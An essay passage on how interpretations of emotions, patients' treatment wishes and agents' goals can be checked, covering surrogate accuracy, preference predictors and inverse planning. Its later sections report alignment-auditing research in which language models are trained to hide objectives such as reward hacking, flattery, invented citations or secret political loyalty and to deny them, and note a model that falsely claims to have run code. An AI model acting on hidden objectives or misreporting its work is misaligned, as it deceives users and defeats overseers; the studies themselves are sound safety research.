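Veridical scoring therefore still relies mostly on agreement, though among better-informed people, with an independent check wherever the research behind an answer did not rely on people's readings of one another. Even so, the change matters for the claim that agreement is the *standard* of correctness. In 2001 the authors argued that a good answer should match the consensus, but in 2025 they treat the experts' agreement as evidence of what research supports and accept that the experts can be unsure.

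### Why the authors dropped the target's own report

*Target scoring* is a more direct check. Test-takers judge what a particular person (the target) felt, and the target's own report supplies the right answer. The authors had tried this with an earlier test, using what the people in its photographs said they had felt. In 2025 they list it as a discarded approach because it works for only some questions and some targets respond idiosyncratically.

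Barchard and Russell add that perhaps nobody asked the person in the photograph what they felt, that a question about the meaning of a word involves no such person to ask, and that people can be wrong about their own feelings. These are good reasons not to base a whole test on people's reports of what they felt.

Idiosyncratic targets pose a different problem. Suppose a man smiles at a funeral because he is relieved that a long illness is over, and everyone who sees the photograph thinks he is hiding his grief. A question about him would be a poor measure of skill, since nothing in the photograph could reveal the truth, but "relieved" is still the correct answer. If the authors drop the question because nobody could be expected to get it right, they improve the test but also remove a case in which the consensus was wrong.

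An attribution of values usually has to be right about one person, even when that person is unusual. The letter showing that the watch was a present for the man's brother would make him a bad test target, but it is also the best evidence of why he bought the watch.

### Language models and the answer keys

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five other published tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that had originally validated the tests. None of the five keys came from a vote of the general public:

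| Test | What test-takers choose | Basis of the key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone in a difficult situation | Experts' judgement | 52% | 78% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Usually, the emotion someone is most likely to feel | A theory of how appraisals of events produce emotions | 60% | 78% |
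| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, Blends | The two emotions that best describe an experience | Patterns of cues for each emotion, from theory and data | 67% | 85% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | What they themselves would think | A classification of coping strategies as adaptive or maladaptive | 56% | 86% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | What they themselves would do about someone else's emotion | A theory of when each style of handling conflict is appropriate | 45% | 75% |

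The models chose the answers supported by experts and psychological theories more often than these groups of people did. That shows the models read people correctly only to the extent that the answer key is correct. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options for what Alfonso is most likely to feel include relief and regret. Alfonso is fictional, so nobody can ask him, but researchers could ask people who have lost an unpleasant supervisor what they felt. The majority answer would be good evidence of what people usually feel, because each person would be describing their own experience instead of guessing at Alfonso's. It still wouldn't show what any particular employee felt.

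The gap is harder to interpret on the two Geneva workplace tests, because they ask people what they would think or do. In one question, a boss complains that someone who has just finished an important project neglected other work. Respondents earn credit for thinking that bosses are never fully satisfied, but not for thinking "I should have been better organised". Someone who knows which thought is healthier but honestly reports the other loses marks. The human average may therefore partly reflect people's habits, whereas a language model has no comparable history of dealing with bosses to report.

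Schlegel and colleagues also found that the models agreed closely with one another (an intraclass correlation of .88 across 105 questions) and generally did better on the questions people found easier. The six models may have learned the same theories, or even the published questions, from similar text, so their agreement doesn't count as six independent confirmations of the answer keys.

The researchers then told ChatGPT-4 the right answers to any original questions it had missed and had it write a new version of each test, including the answer key. In five studies with 467 people in all, average scores were almost the same on the originals (62%) and the new versions (63%), and the two sets of scores correlated at .46. The gap between versions was much larger on individual tests. On the new version of the test about blended emotions, people matched the model's key only 47% of the time, compared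 with 68% on the original. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the model wrote harder questions or marked some good answers as wrong.

The same doubt applies to answer keys made by people. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated how plausible a model's "wrong" answers were on the test that includes Alfonso. Some of those answers were reasonable interpretations. The review also criticizes the test for assuming Western norms about when people should show their feelings.

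Models do less well on some newer questions. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 480 expert-written questions in Chinese and English. On the parts with fixed answers, the models averaged between about 40% and 64%, depending on the model and the language. They did especially badly at recognising hidden emotions, where no model scored above 39% in English.

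In one of these questions, a senior employee calls a younger colleague's proposal immature without giving specific criticisms, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The experts chose aversion or dissatisfaction as the correct answer, but most models chose grievance. If the experts are right, the models made the same mistake. But the colleague could easily feel both, and neither the experts' choice nor the models' agreement can settle the matter without more information about the colleague.

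Questions about what someone should do raise a further problem, because the best response depends on what that person wants. Fiori and colleagues give the example of an employee who gets negative feedback from a supervisor. Suppressing anger may be effective if the employee wants to preserve the relationship, but less so if they want to protect their self-esteem. Test writers who score one response as best without specifying the aim have already attributed a value to the employee. The MSCEIT 2 partly avoids this by stating the emotional outcome that an effective response should achieve.

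*The Personalization Trap* (2025) examines how a model's memory of its user affects its answers on two of these tests. For one test, the researchers turned the scenarios into requests for advice, such as what to do about feeling anxious before a presentation. They assumed that the correct answers should not change with the user's profile. That is reasonable if the profile contains only irrelevant details, such as a name. But good advice might well be different if the profile shows that the user is giving the presentation only to please a parent and would rather leave the job.

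## Relatives who predict what a patient would want

Hospitals have to treat patients even when their wishes are hard to guess, whereas test writers can drop a question about someone who felt something nobody would have guessed. Margaret, a hypothetical 78-year-old patient, has had a stroke and cannot speak. Her three children all tell the doctor that she would not want a ventilator.

In many parts of the world, doctors expect relatives to use *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this into a question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. The children's agreement is relevant only to the question. Nobody can ask Margaret now, but researchers can test relatives like hers by comparing their predictions with the answers of patients who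 can still be asked.

### How often relatives are right

In one scenario, patients imagine that a major stroke has left them in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine. After a few months, the doctor thinks they are unlikely to wake. Each patient says whether they would want the doctor to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and a relative separately predicts the patient's answer.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, covered 16 studies of this kind. The studies compared 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and *surrogates* (the relatives or others who would decide for them). The surrogates correctly predicted the patients' answers about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed.

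*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a later review, reports similar figures. The median accuracy was 71%, and the middle half of the results fell between 64% and 75%. The results ranged from 33% to 100%, but both extremes came from a single experiment with 14 pairs.

Relatives tend to think they know more than they do. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over with those of their partners. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Yet 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation, and 41.8% were wrong about whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner. More confident people were somewhat more accurate. Out of three questions, those who felt they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well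 averaged about half a correct answer more than those who admitted they did not.

The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate when they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand, but the studies Clayton and colleagues collected had mixed results. In Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when patient and surrogate had discussed end-of-life care in detail. Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 couples found that discussion made surrogates less likely to be unsure but no less likely to be wrong. Experiments are more informative, because families who talk may also differ from other families in ways that affect accuracy. In one with 60 pairs, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher made better predictions than surrogates who did not. In the experiment with 14 pairs, all the surrogates who watched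 a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Discussion may help little if the patient and surrogate are picturing different illnesses.

Doctors predict patients' wishes less accurately than relatives do in several studies, according to Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Researchers usually compare each group with the patient. *Substituted judgment* (1991), for example, compared the views of family members and primary care providers with the decisions of chronically ill elderly patients about resuscitation. How often each group is right does not determine how often they agree with each other. If relatives are right about 68% of yes-or-no questions and doctors about 60%, they could agree on anywhere from 28% to 92% of the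 questions. If they agreed on 28%, they would always be right when they agreed. If they agreed on 92%, they would be right only 65% of the time when they agreed, because they would be making most of their mistakes together. A doctor who shares the children's opinion of Margaret may therefore provide very little extra evidence that it is correct.

### Reading a patient by projection

Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, asked surrogates what the patient would want and what they would want for themselves. The predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the patients', a pattern psychologists call *projection*.

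Other results fit this explanation. Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 235 pairs in which surrogates were more often wrong when they and the patient rated the quality of life in an imagined illness differently. In Sulmasy's 1998 study, surrogates with experience of life-sustaining treatments were less accurate than those without it. Perhaps they relied on what they had seen instead of on what the patient thought, although the study cannot show this. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney found that surrogates' decisions differed more from the patient's when the possible outcome was an impaired life than when it was death.

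Projection is often a reasonable way to guess. If a daughter has never discussed ventilators with her mother, her own wishes are at least some evidence of what people want, and better evidence if she and her mother are alike. But this makes a good score hard to interpret. If a husband and wife want the same thing in 68% of scenarios, a husband who always gives his own answer will be right 68% of the time without knowing anything about his wife in particular. To find out what he knows about her, researchers have to look at the scenarios in which they want different things.

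Margaret's children grew up in the same house and may have similar feelings about illness. If each of them imagines lying in her bed and recoils, their agreement is mostly evidence of their own feelings. They would agree just as strongly if Margaret were the only one in the family who wanted every chance to live. Ginosar Yaari and colleagues found the same tendency to project in descriptions of people's general values, and Armstrong's empathy modules would share it if they rely partly on what the interpreter would want.

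### The patient's own word

Suppose someone finds a form Margaret signed last month, asking for a ventilator if she ever needs one. Her children may be astonished, but few people would say that they outvote her by three to one. If agreement among interpreters were the standard of correctness, the form would count as one opinion against three. A defender of this standard could count Margaret as an interpreter too, and the best informed one, but then her word wins because of what she knows and whose life it is, regardless of how many people agree.

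The patient's own statement is the strongest single challenge to an interpretation that others agree on, because it concerns this person and this decision. In the Castro experiments, random assignment showed that readers were wrong on average, but it could not correct their reading of any one debater. Margaret's form does not depend on what her children would want for themselves, so it can correct their reading of her even if they all agree.

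Doctors also have another reason to follow the form, because the decision belongs to the patient even if she misjudged what she cared about. So relatives who match her answer have predicted her choice, which can be poor evidence of the values behind it.

Resuscitation is a good example. The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions* puts survival after a cardiac arrest in hospital below 20%, with neurological deficits in about 40% of survivors, and notes that patients frequently overestimate the benefits. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found in a Swiss national survey that people who overestimated survival were more likely to want resuscitation. Their hopes may also have shaped their estimates. But if Margaret asks for resuscitation only because she thinks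 half of all patients survive, a son who knows the real figure and knows she hates long odds might predict she would refuse. Researchers comparing his prediction with her answer would mark him wrong, even though his prediction reflected her values better than her answer did.

Answers also depend on how a question describes the situation. "Unlikely to wake" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Shalowitz and colleagues cite evidence that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers even a 1% chance of a condition they would find acceptable. A patient and a relative who agree completely about her values could therefore give opposite answers because they read "unlikely" differently. Researchers can misread answers for a similar reason. Meier and colleagues call it inconsistent to reject life-prolonging treatment but still want resuscitation. However, their resuscitation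 question was about people's current health, while their treatment question was about a time when they had lost their faculties and doctors thought recovery unlikely. Someone who enjoys life now but would not want to live in that condition can consistently want resuscitation now and reject life-prolonging treatment then.

Wishes also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Some of these changes follow a common pattern. Healthy people often say they would refuse aggressive treatment if they became severely disabled, because they cannot imagine coping, and then find that they do cope. Even if relatives remembered exactly what patients said last year, some would be wrong about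 what those patients want now.

Whether a patient's later, more considered answer should override her earlier one depends on why the answer changed. If Margaret learns the survival figures and withdraws her request for resuscitation, the new answer is probably a better guide to what she wanted all along, since only her belief about the odds has changed. If she dreads life in a wheelchair and then enjoys it, she may have discovered what she already valued or begun to value something else, and we can't tell which from her two answers. If she gives different answers on the same afternoon because the question was worded differently, the second answer has no more authority just because it came later.

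While Margaret can speak, the best available remedy is to ask her which answer she stands by, but her reply is another answer, open to the same influences. Once she can no longer decide, other people must judge which of her statements counts, which requires a normative assumption. If her children say that the form "wasn't really her", they are interpreting her again, and the form can't be used to check that interpretation.

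### Matching the typical patient

Surrogates predict better than a coin toss, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also describes them as no more reliable than chance. A prediction that follows the majority is much harder to beat. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over about four treatments in nine imagined illnesses. Guessing that each patient wanted what most patients wanted worked as well as asking the surrogate the patient had chosen. When Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) followed such preferences over time, the majority's choices predicted better than the surrogates did. The majority also came to refuse treatment in more of the scenarios, so predictions based on majority choices need fresh data.

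Shalowitz and colleagues tried an even cruder rule in 2007. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and refuse it otherwise. Many scenarios gave no figures, so the researchers predicted refusal when the prognosis was described in negative terms. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than the 68% in the earlier review, probably because these scenarios were easier.

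A rule that uses no information about Margaret can therefore predict her wishes as well as people who have known her all their lives. Among the Swiss couples, 94.6% of participants said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if there were little hope of recovery. Predicting refusal for everyone would be right about 95% of the time, whereas partners were right 81.3% of the time. Part of that gap arises because some partners said they had no idea, while the rule always gives a prediction.

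Relatives can provide information about an individual patient that a general rule can't, even when the two are equally accurate overall. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator and 20 would want one. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone is right about the 80 and wrong about the 20. Relatives who are right about 70 of the first group and 10 of the second also score 80, but they identify half of the patients who want a ventilator. When one of these relatives says that a patient wants a ventilator, the chance that this is true is one in two, compared with one in five for a patient chosen at random.

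It is less certain how much information of this kind real relatives have. *Accuracy of food preference predictions in couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2019), a German study, found that partners predicted each other's stereotypical tastes better than their idiosyncratic ones. If the same is true of medical wishes, relatives predict best when the patient wants what most people want, which a doctor could guess without their help. Margaret's children may agree because they all think that nobody would want to live like that. They would be right about most people, but they would agree just as firmly if she were an exception.

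### Predictors trained on other patients, and on this one

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. It would use a survey of many people's circumstances and treatment wishes to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. The proposal relied on evidence that treatment wishes vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) notes that Rid and Wendler's claim about accuracy concerned an "average" person.

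Starke and colleagues built the first version to use machine learning (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict who would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added details of the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. But 63.3% of Meier and colleagues' sample from the same Swiss survey wanted resuscitation, so always predicting "yes" would be right about that often, and the best model improved on it by only about seven points.

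Some critics object that such predictors, even when accurate, treat Margaret as a member of a group and ignore her reasons. In response, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised* predictor in 2024, a large language model that would be trained further on what she had written or on material about her. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. It counts the Swiss models as an early relative of the personalised predictor, although those use different methods.

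Tests of language models on patients' choices suggest that learning about the individual is harder than learning about the average. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, predict choices between two donor kidneys. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient and 80.0% after seeing five, and the margins of error overlap. The 605 patients were synthetic. A statistical model fitted to real patients' answers had generated their choices, so GPT-4 was inferring preferences from the output of a formula, which may be more regular than any real person's choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), GPT-4 did much worse at predicting the choices of synthetic cancer patients. It scored 53% after five sample questions and 64% after ten, when a coin toss would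 score 50%. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine in Singapore, reports a higher figure of 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype of a system that learns a person's priorities from a series of scenarios. It doesn't say whether participants answered before they saw the prototype's suggestions. If they answered afterwards, a well-argued recommendation may have persuaded some of them to agree. None of these overall figures shows how well a predictor does with people who differ from the majority. A fair test would score those people separately and compare the predictor with both their relatives and the simple majority rule.

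Earp and colleagues acknowledge that even if a predictor passed, nobody could confirm its prediction about Margaret once she had lost the ability to decide. If she dies, she cannot say whether it was right, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she says. They recommend testing predictors on competent people, as researchers have done with relatives. Where possible, they would also test them on people close to losing capacity, comparing those people's answers with predictions made from earlier information.

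Ballantyne and Style, commenting on the proposal, suggested using the predictor earlier, to draft instructions that the person could correct while still well. Margaret would then read in the draft that she did not want a ventilator, and could cross that out.

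## Goal-inference models checked against observers and against goals fixed in advance

Margaret can correct a draft about herself because she is the person it describes. When the target is a character on a screen or a language model, someone else may know its goal because they chose that goal in advance. Researchers could use such targets to test whether a computer model that infers goals from behaviour gets them right. The best-known studies of these models instead tested whether the models' inferences matched people's judgments.

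### Working back from a route to a goal

The main method is *inverse planning*. It assumes that an agent acts roughly rationally, works out how probable each possible goal would make the observed actions, and uses Bayes' rule to turn the results into probabilities for the goals:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term is how likely each goal seemed before the agent moved. Calculating the term before it requires a planner. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses one that favours more efficient ways of reaching the goal, with a number β setting how strongly. The agent moves at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best step when β is large.

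Suppose a dot can get past a wall by going round it or through a gap. Letter A is 10 steps away by the route round the wall and 11 through the gap. Letter B is 13 steps away round the wall and 10 through the gap. If we treat the route as a single choice and set β to 1, then

P(round | A) = 1 / (1 + e^(10 − 11)) ≈ 0.73

P(round | B) = 1 / (1 + e^(13 − 10)) ≈ 0.05

The dot goes round. If both letters seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is heading for A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05), or about 0.94.

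That confidence depends heavily on β. If β is 0.2, which describes a more erratic agent, the probability of A is only 0.61. If β is −1, the agent prefers longer routes, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-greedy planner. The probability of A is then 0.22, and B is the better guess. The dot takes the same route in all three cases. Modellers rule out negative values of β in advance, which is a normative assumption.

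### What a good fit to observers shows

Baker and colleagues showed people dots moving through a maze, and told them that the dots were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, the animation paused partway and participants rated how likely each of three letters was to be the alien's goal. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they watched an alien make several trips and predicted its route from a new starting place. The researchers compared the participants' average answers with those of four models, which differed in what they assumed about goals:

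| Assumption about the goal | Current goal (16 people) | Earlier goal (16 people) | Next route (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | .82 | .57 | −.03 |
| A goal that can change | .97 | .95 | .54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | .93 | .58 | .96 |
| Whichever letter the dot last moved towards | .96 | .91 | .54 |

The figures are correlations, and the best are very high. People apparently allowed for a change of mind in the first two experiments and for a stop on the way in the third. But a high correlation in one task is weak evidence that people reason as the model does. In the first experiment, the crude rule in the bottom row did almost as well as the best model because all four models gave similar answers on most of the paths.

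The correlations measure how closely the model's readings match people's readings. They would be just as high if the model and the people made the same mistakes, and on some paths they may have. Baker and colleagues drew each path by choosing which letter the dot was heading for, then whether it would go round the wall or through the gap. On some of the paths to B, the dot went round even though there was a gap. When the dot was just past the wall, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, and the best-fitting model showed the same pattern. If the right letter is the one the experimenters chose, both favoured the wrong letter, and their agreement still counted in the model's favour.

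The participants' reading was sensible, since an alien that wanted to reach B would normally have used the gap. It is also doubtful that B was ever the dot's goal, because the experimenters had B in mind when they drew the path but no planner was pursuing it. A stricter test would let a program with a known goal and planner choose its own route. Baker and colleagues themselves call for research on how well people's intuitive models of action match how people actually produce it.

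In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), participants watched an agent move among parts and judged which product it wanted to make. Their answers correlated at .765 with those of a full inverse planning model, and the fit tended to get worse as the tasks became more complex. This shows that the people and the model diverged, but not which was further from the truth.

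The man with the watch may have acted against his own plans, which none of the models in the table allows for. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, extended inverse planning to agents with false beliefs and poor self-control. Their agents multiply the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), so they give more weight to nearby rewards. One of them, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop she passes on the way.

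Some invented numbers show why she might do this. Suppose k is 1, the cafe is worth 10 to her and the donuts are worth 6. At the start, the cafe is five steps away and feels worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7, while the donuts are three steps away and feel worth 6/4 = 1.5, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts feel worth their full 6, but the cafe is still two steps away and feels worth only 10/3 ≈ 3.3. A model that allowed only for random error would tend to infer that Alice prefers donuts. Another agent, Beth, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

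Evans and colleagues asked people to explain these routes. The 120 participants who had already seen evidence that the agent liked the cafe gave their highest ratings to explanations based on temptation. Another 71 participants, who had not seen such evidence, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned a preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that there was a closer donut shop, more often than temptation. The model also ranked those explanations above temptation.

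In a third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, and 54% of them thought it preferred the cafe. The model gave that answer a probability of 59%. The two figures are close, but the first is the share of people who chose the cafe and the second is the model's confidence in that answer. If all 50 people had shared the model's 59% confidence and picked the likelier answer, all 50 would have picked the cafe. Instead they split almost evenly, so there was hardly a shared interpretation for the model to match.

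Evans and colleagues used people as the standard because they assumed that people are experts at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations. They considered this a temporary solution and listed finding an alternative standard as one of two priorities for further work.

### Objectives planted in language models

Language models offer such an alternative because trainers can plant an objective and keep a record of it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective, that is, to seek high scores in ways the scoring's designers did not intend, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

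Four teams are too few to show how often auditors succeed, but the check was demanding. The training records, like Margaret's form, concern one particular target, so they would have counted against all four teams if the teams had agreed on some other objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of targets. They trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Combining two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it produced 56 models. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated by questioning a target and listing ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

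The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations. With the most useful tool, which had a second model write many passages of text for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. The training method also made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

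Because the researchers knew the answers, they could also see what misled investigators. In some runs, the investigator could read summaries from Petri, an automated tool that had already tested the target. When investigators used the summaries, they questioned the target about a third as often as usual. In half of those runs, they used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as that the target wanted to preserve itself. Nobody had planted self-preservation, and investigators without the summaries almost never suggested it. Someone who saw only the investigators' notes might have taken this agreement as confirmation. With the summaries, investigators found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but they found a concern for animals in only 37 instead of 60.

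One target became increasingly peppy during a conversation. The summaries described this accurately, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Targets' self-reports could also mislead. When the researchers altered targets' internal activity to make them more honest, the targets often reported faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

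These success rates are only as reliable as the scoring. Another language model decided whether a guess matched the planted behaviour, and allowing an investigator ten guesses was lenient. The scoring could also be too strict, because Llama already had quirks before the training began. An investigator could correctly describe one of these and still fail because nobody had planted it.

### Whether the planted goal is really there

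Training records show what the trainers tried to plant. To find out whether the model acquired it, researchers mostly look at its behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists criteria for models with planted behaviours, the first being that the model reliably shows the behaviour in the situations meant to trigger it. Sheshadri and colleagues checked this by putting each of their 56 models in 50 scenarios and having a language model score the responses. All of them showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama did.

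*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate, less reassuring check on 13 smaller versions of these models. Only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough, compared with the original model, to meet criteria fixed beforehand. In the other six, the planting may have failed, the original model may already have behaved the same way (which is quite possible for flattery), or the screening may have missed the behaviour. If the planting failed in a model trained to be secretly loyal to Russia, an auditor who finds no such loyalty is right about the model, even though that answer would be marked wrong against the training records.

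Kane and colleagues also developed a way to find habits that questioning misses. They train a small fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour and measure how readily the model adopts it. They tested this on five pairs of models, in which only one model of each pair had a bad habit, and that habit appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the models with the habit from those without it. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, the model with the habit adopted the behaviour more strongly than its counterpart in every pair.

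A habit still has to be interpreted before it counts as a value. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one of their models as an assistant that "secretly wants" users to become attached to it. They trained it on documents or sample conversations in which the assistant, PRISM-4, encourages attachment. The model may have come to want this, or it may be playing an assistant that wants it, since the researchers trained Llama to play a role and tell it in each conversation that it is PRISM-4. Both readings fit the training records, and more conversations would not necessarily decide between them, because behaviour alone cannot show which combination of reward function and planner produced it.

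A planted objective is an independent check on auditors who have seen only what the model does, because the trainers wrote down their description of the objective first. It does not test the assumption that a model trained to act as if it wants something has come to want it, and trainers and auditors may share that assumption. A simulated character whose code lists its rewards avoids this problem.

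### Assigned preferences and inferred ones

Trainers can also give a model a preference just by describing it in the prompt. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compares preferences assigned in this way with preferences inferred from choices. The researchers wrote instructions for 23 profiles, such as caring only about one's own money or only about the environment. Three language models followed each profile in three games with a scripted partner. The researchers then inferred the weights in a reward function which, leaving out a constant, is

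U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a·Y] − θ_eq·|X − Y| + θ_env·E

Here X is the model's earnings, Y is the partner's earnings and E is the effect on the environment. The weight on money is θ_m, and θ_a is the share of that weight given to the partner's earnings. The weight on avoiding inequality is θ_eq, and the weight on the environment is θ_env. At the same time, the researchers estimated five ways the planner might fall short, including looking only one round ahead, repeating the last move and occasionally choosing at random.

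The inferred weights broadly matched the instructions, with correlations between .87 and .92 in the three games, but some were far too low. Models told to care only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. The average inferred weight was .88 in one game and .99 in another, but .42 in a game about taking resources from a shared stock.

The researchers tested which weights better predicted choices in held-out scenarios. In one version, they fixed the weights at their intended values and estimated only the planner. In the other, they estimated both the weights and the planner. The second version predicted better on every measure in all three games.

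A model's values are the preferences it acquired, which may differ from the intended weights. Similarly, a shop owner can tell a new assistant to put customers first, and the assistant may not do it. The intended weights are still good evidence of what the model values, because instructions usually have some effect.

The inferred weights are not necessarily the acquired ones either. They may predict better because they reflect planning mistakes that the five mechanisms leave out. Suppose a model cares only about the environment but overestimates how fast the shared stock recovers. It takes too much, and the method attributes this to caring about money. The intended weight of 1 would then be correct, even though the inferred .42 predicts the model's choices better. These motives are also hard to distinguish in the shared-stock game, since taking less can both protect the stock and raise the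 model's own earnings.

Some evidence suggests that the departures are more than misunderstandings of one game. Weights inferred from one game usually matched those inferred from another about as closely as the instructions did, and for inequality they usually matched more closely. A mistake about how a particular stock recovers should not carry over to another game, although a general weakness in planning could. The researchers acknowledge that estimating preferences and planning together does not uniquely separate the two.

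They also ran the language models without assigning any preference. On questionnaire-style choices, all three gave about equal weight to their own earnings and another person's. In the games, they gave nearly all the weight to their own. A model fitted to the questionnaire answers underestimated how much the language models would earn for themselves even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so trouble with planning ahead cannot explain the whole gap. But we can't say whether the questionnaires or the games came closer to what the language models value, because there was no assigned preference to compare them with.

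### Targets whose values nobody installed

People are like these models without instructions. An experimenter can give someone a goal for a few minutes, such as by paying a volunteer to reach a red door without being noticed, and then ask observers what the volunteer was trying to do. This would test how well observers infer an assigned goal, but not how well they infer values, because the payment explains only why the volunteer wants to reach the door. It doesn't explain what the money is for or how much it matters to the volunteer.

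The man with the watch has no training record. His parents may have tried to raise him to be thrifty, and a diary recording this would be some evidence about him. But if the intended preference were always the right answer, no upbringing could fail, because a child's values would be whatever the parents intended.

We can also infer little about how well interpreters read people from their success with planted objectives. In *AuditBench*, success rates differed by a factor of more than two between groups of models that had the same behaviours and differed only in their training. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting a narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, which may make it easier to find than a tendency that developed more diffusely, as human values presumably do. The failures are more informative. If investigators who read the same summary all follow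 the same false lead when the answer is on record, there is no reason to think that a man's friends couldn't make the same kind of shared mistake about his values, for which there is no recorded answer.

Researchers can still check attributions when nobody planted a behaviour in the model, if they have methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way. An earlier search through many prompts found that one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code it has not run, but found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues tested all three behaviours with their training method. When they trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the false claims reached 64% of their level under full training, and the other two behaviours did not appear.

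The two methods work very differently, so their agreement is better evidence of what Qwen tends to do than a second search with similar prompts would have been. The agreement does not show whether Qwen makes these claims to please the user or because it fails to register that it has not run anything.

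## Language models trained on human text as interpreters

In the experiments with planted objectives, a language model was the interpreter, and the trainers' records showed when it was wrong. No such record exists for the man with the watch, but anyone can ask a language model about him. It will probably answer much as his friends would. Models already match the answer keys of several emotion tests better than most people do.

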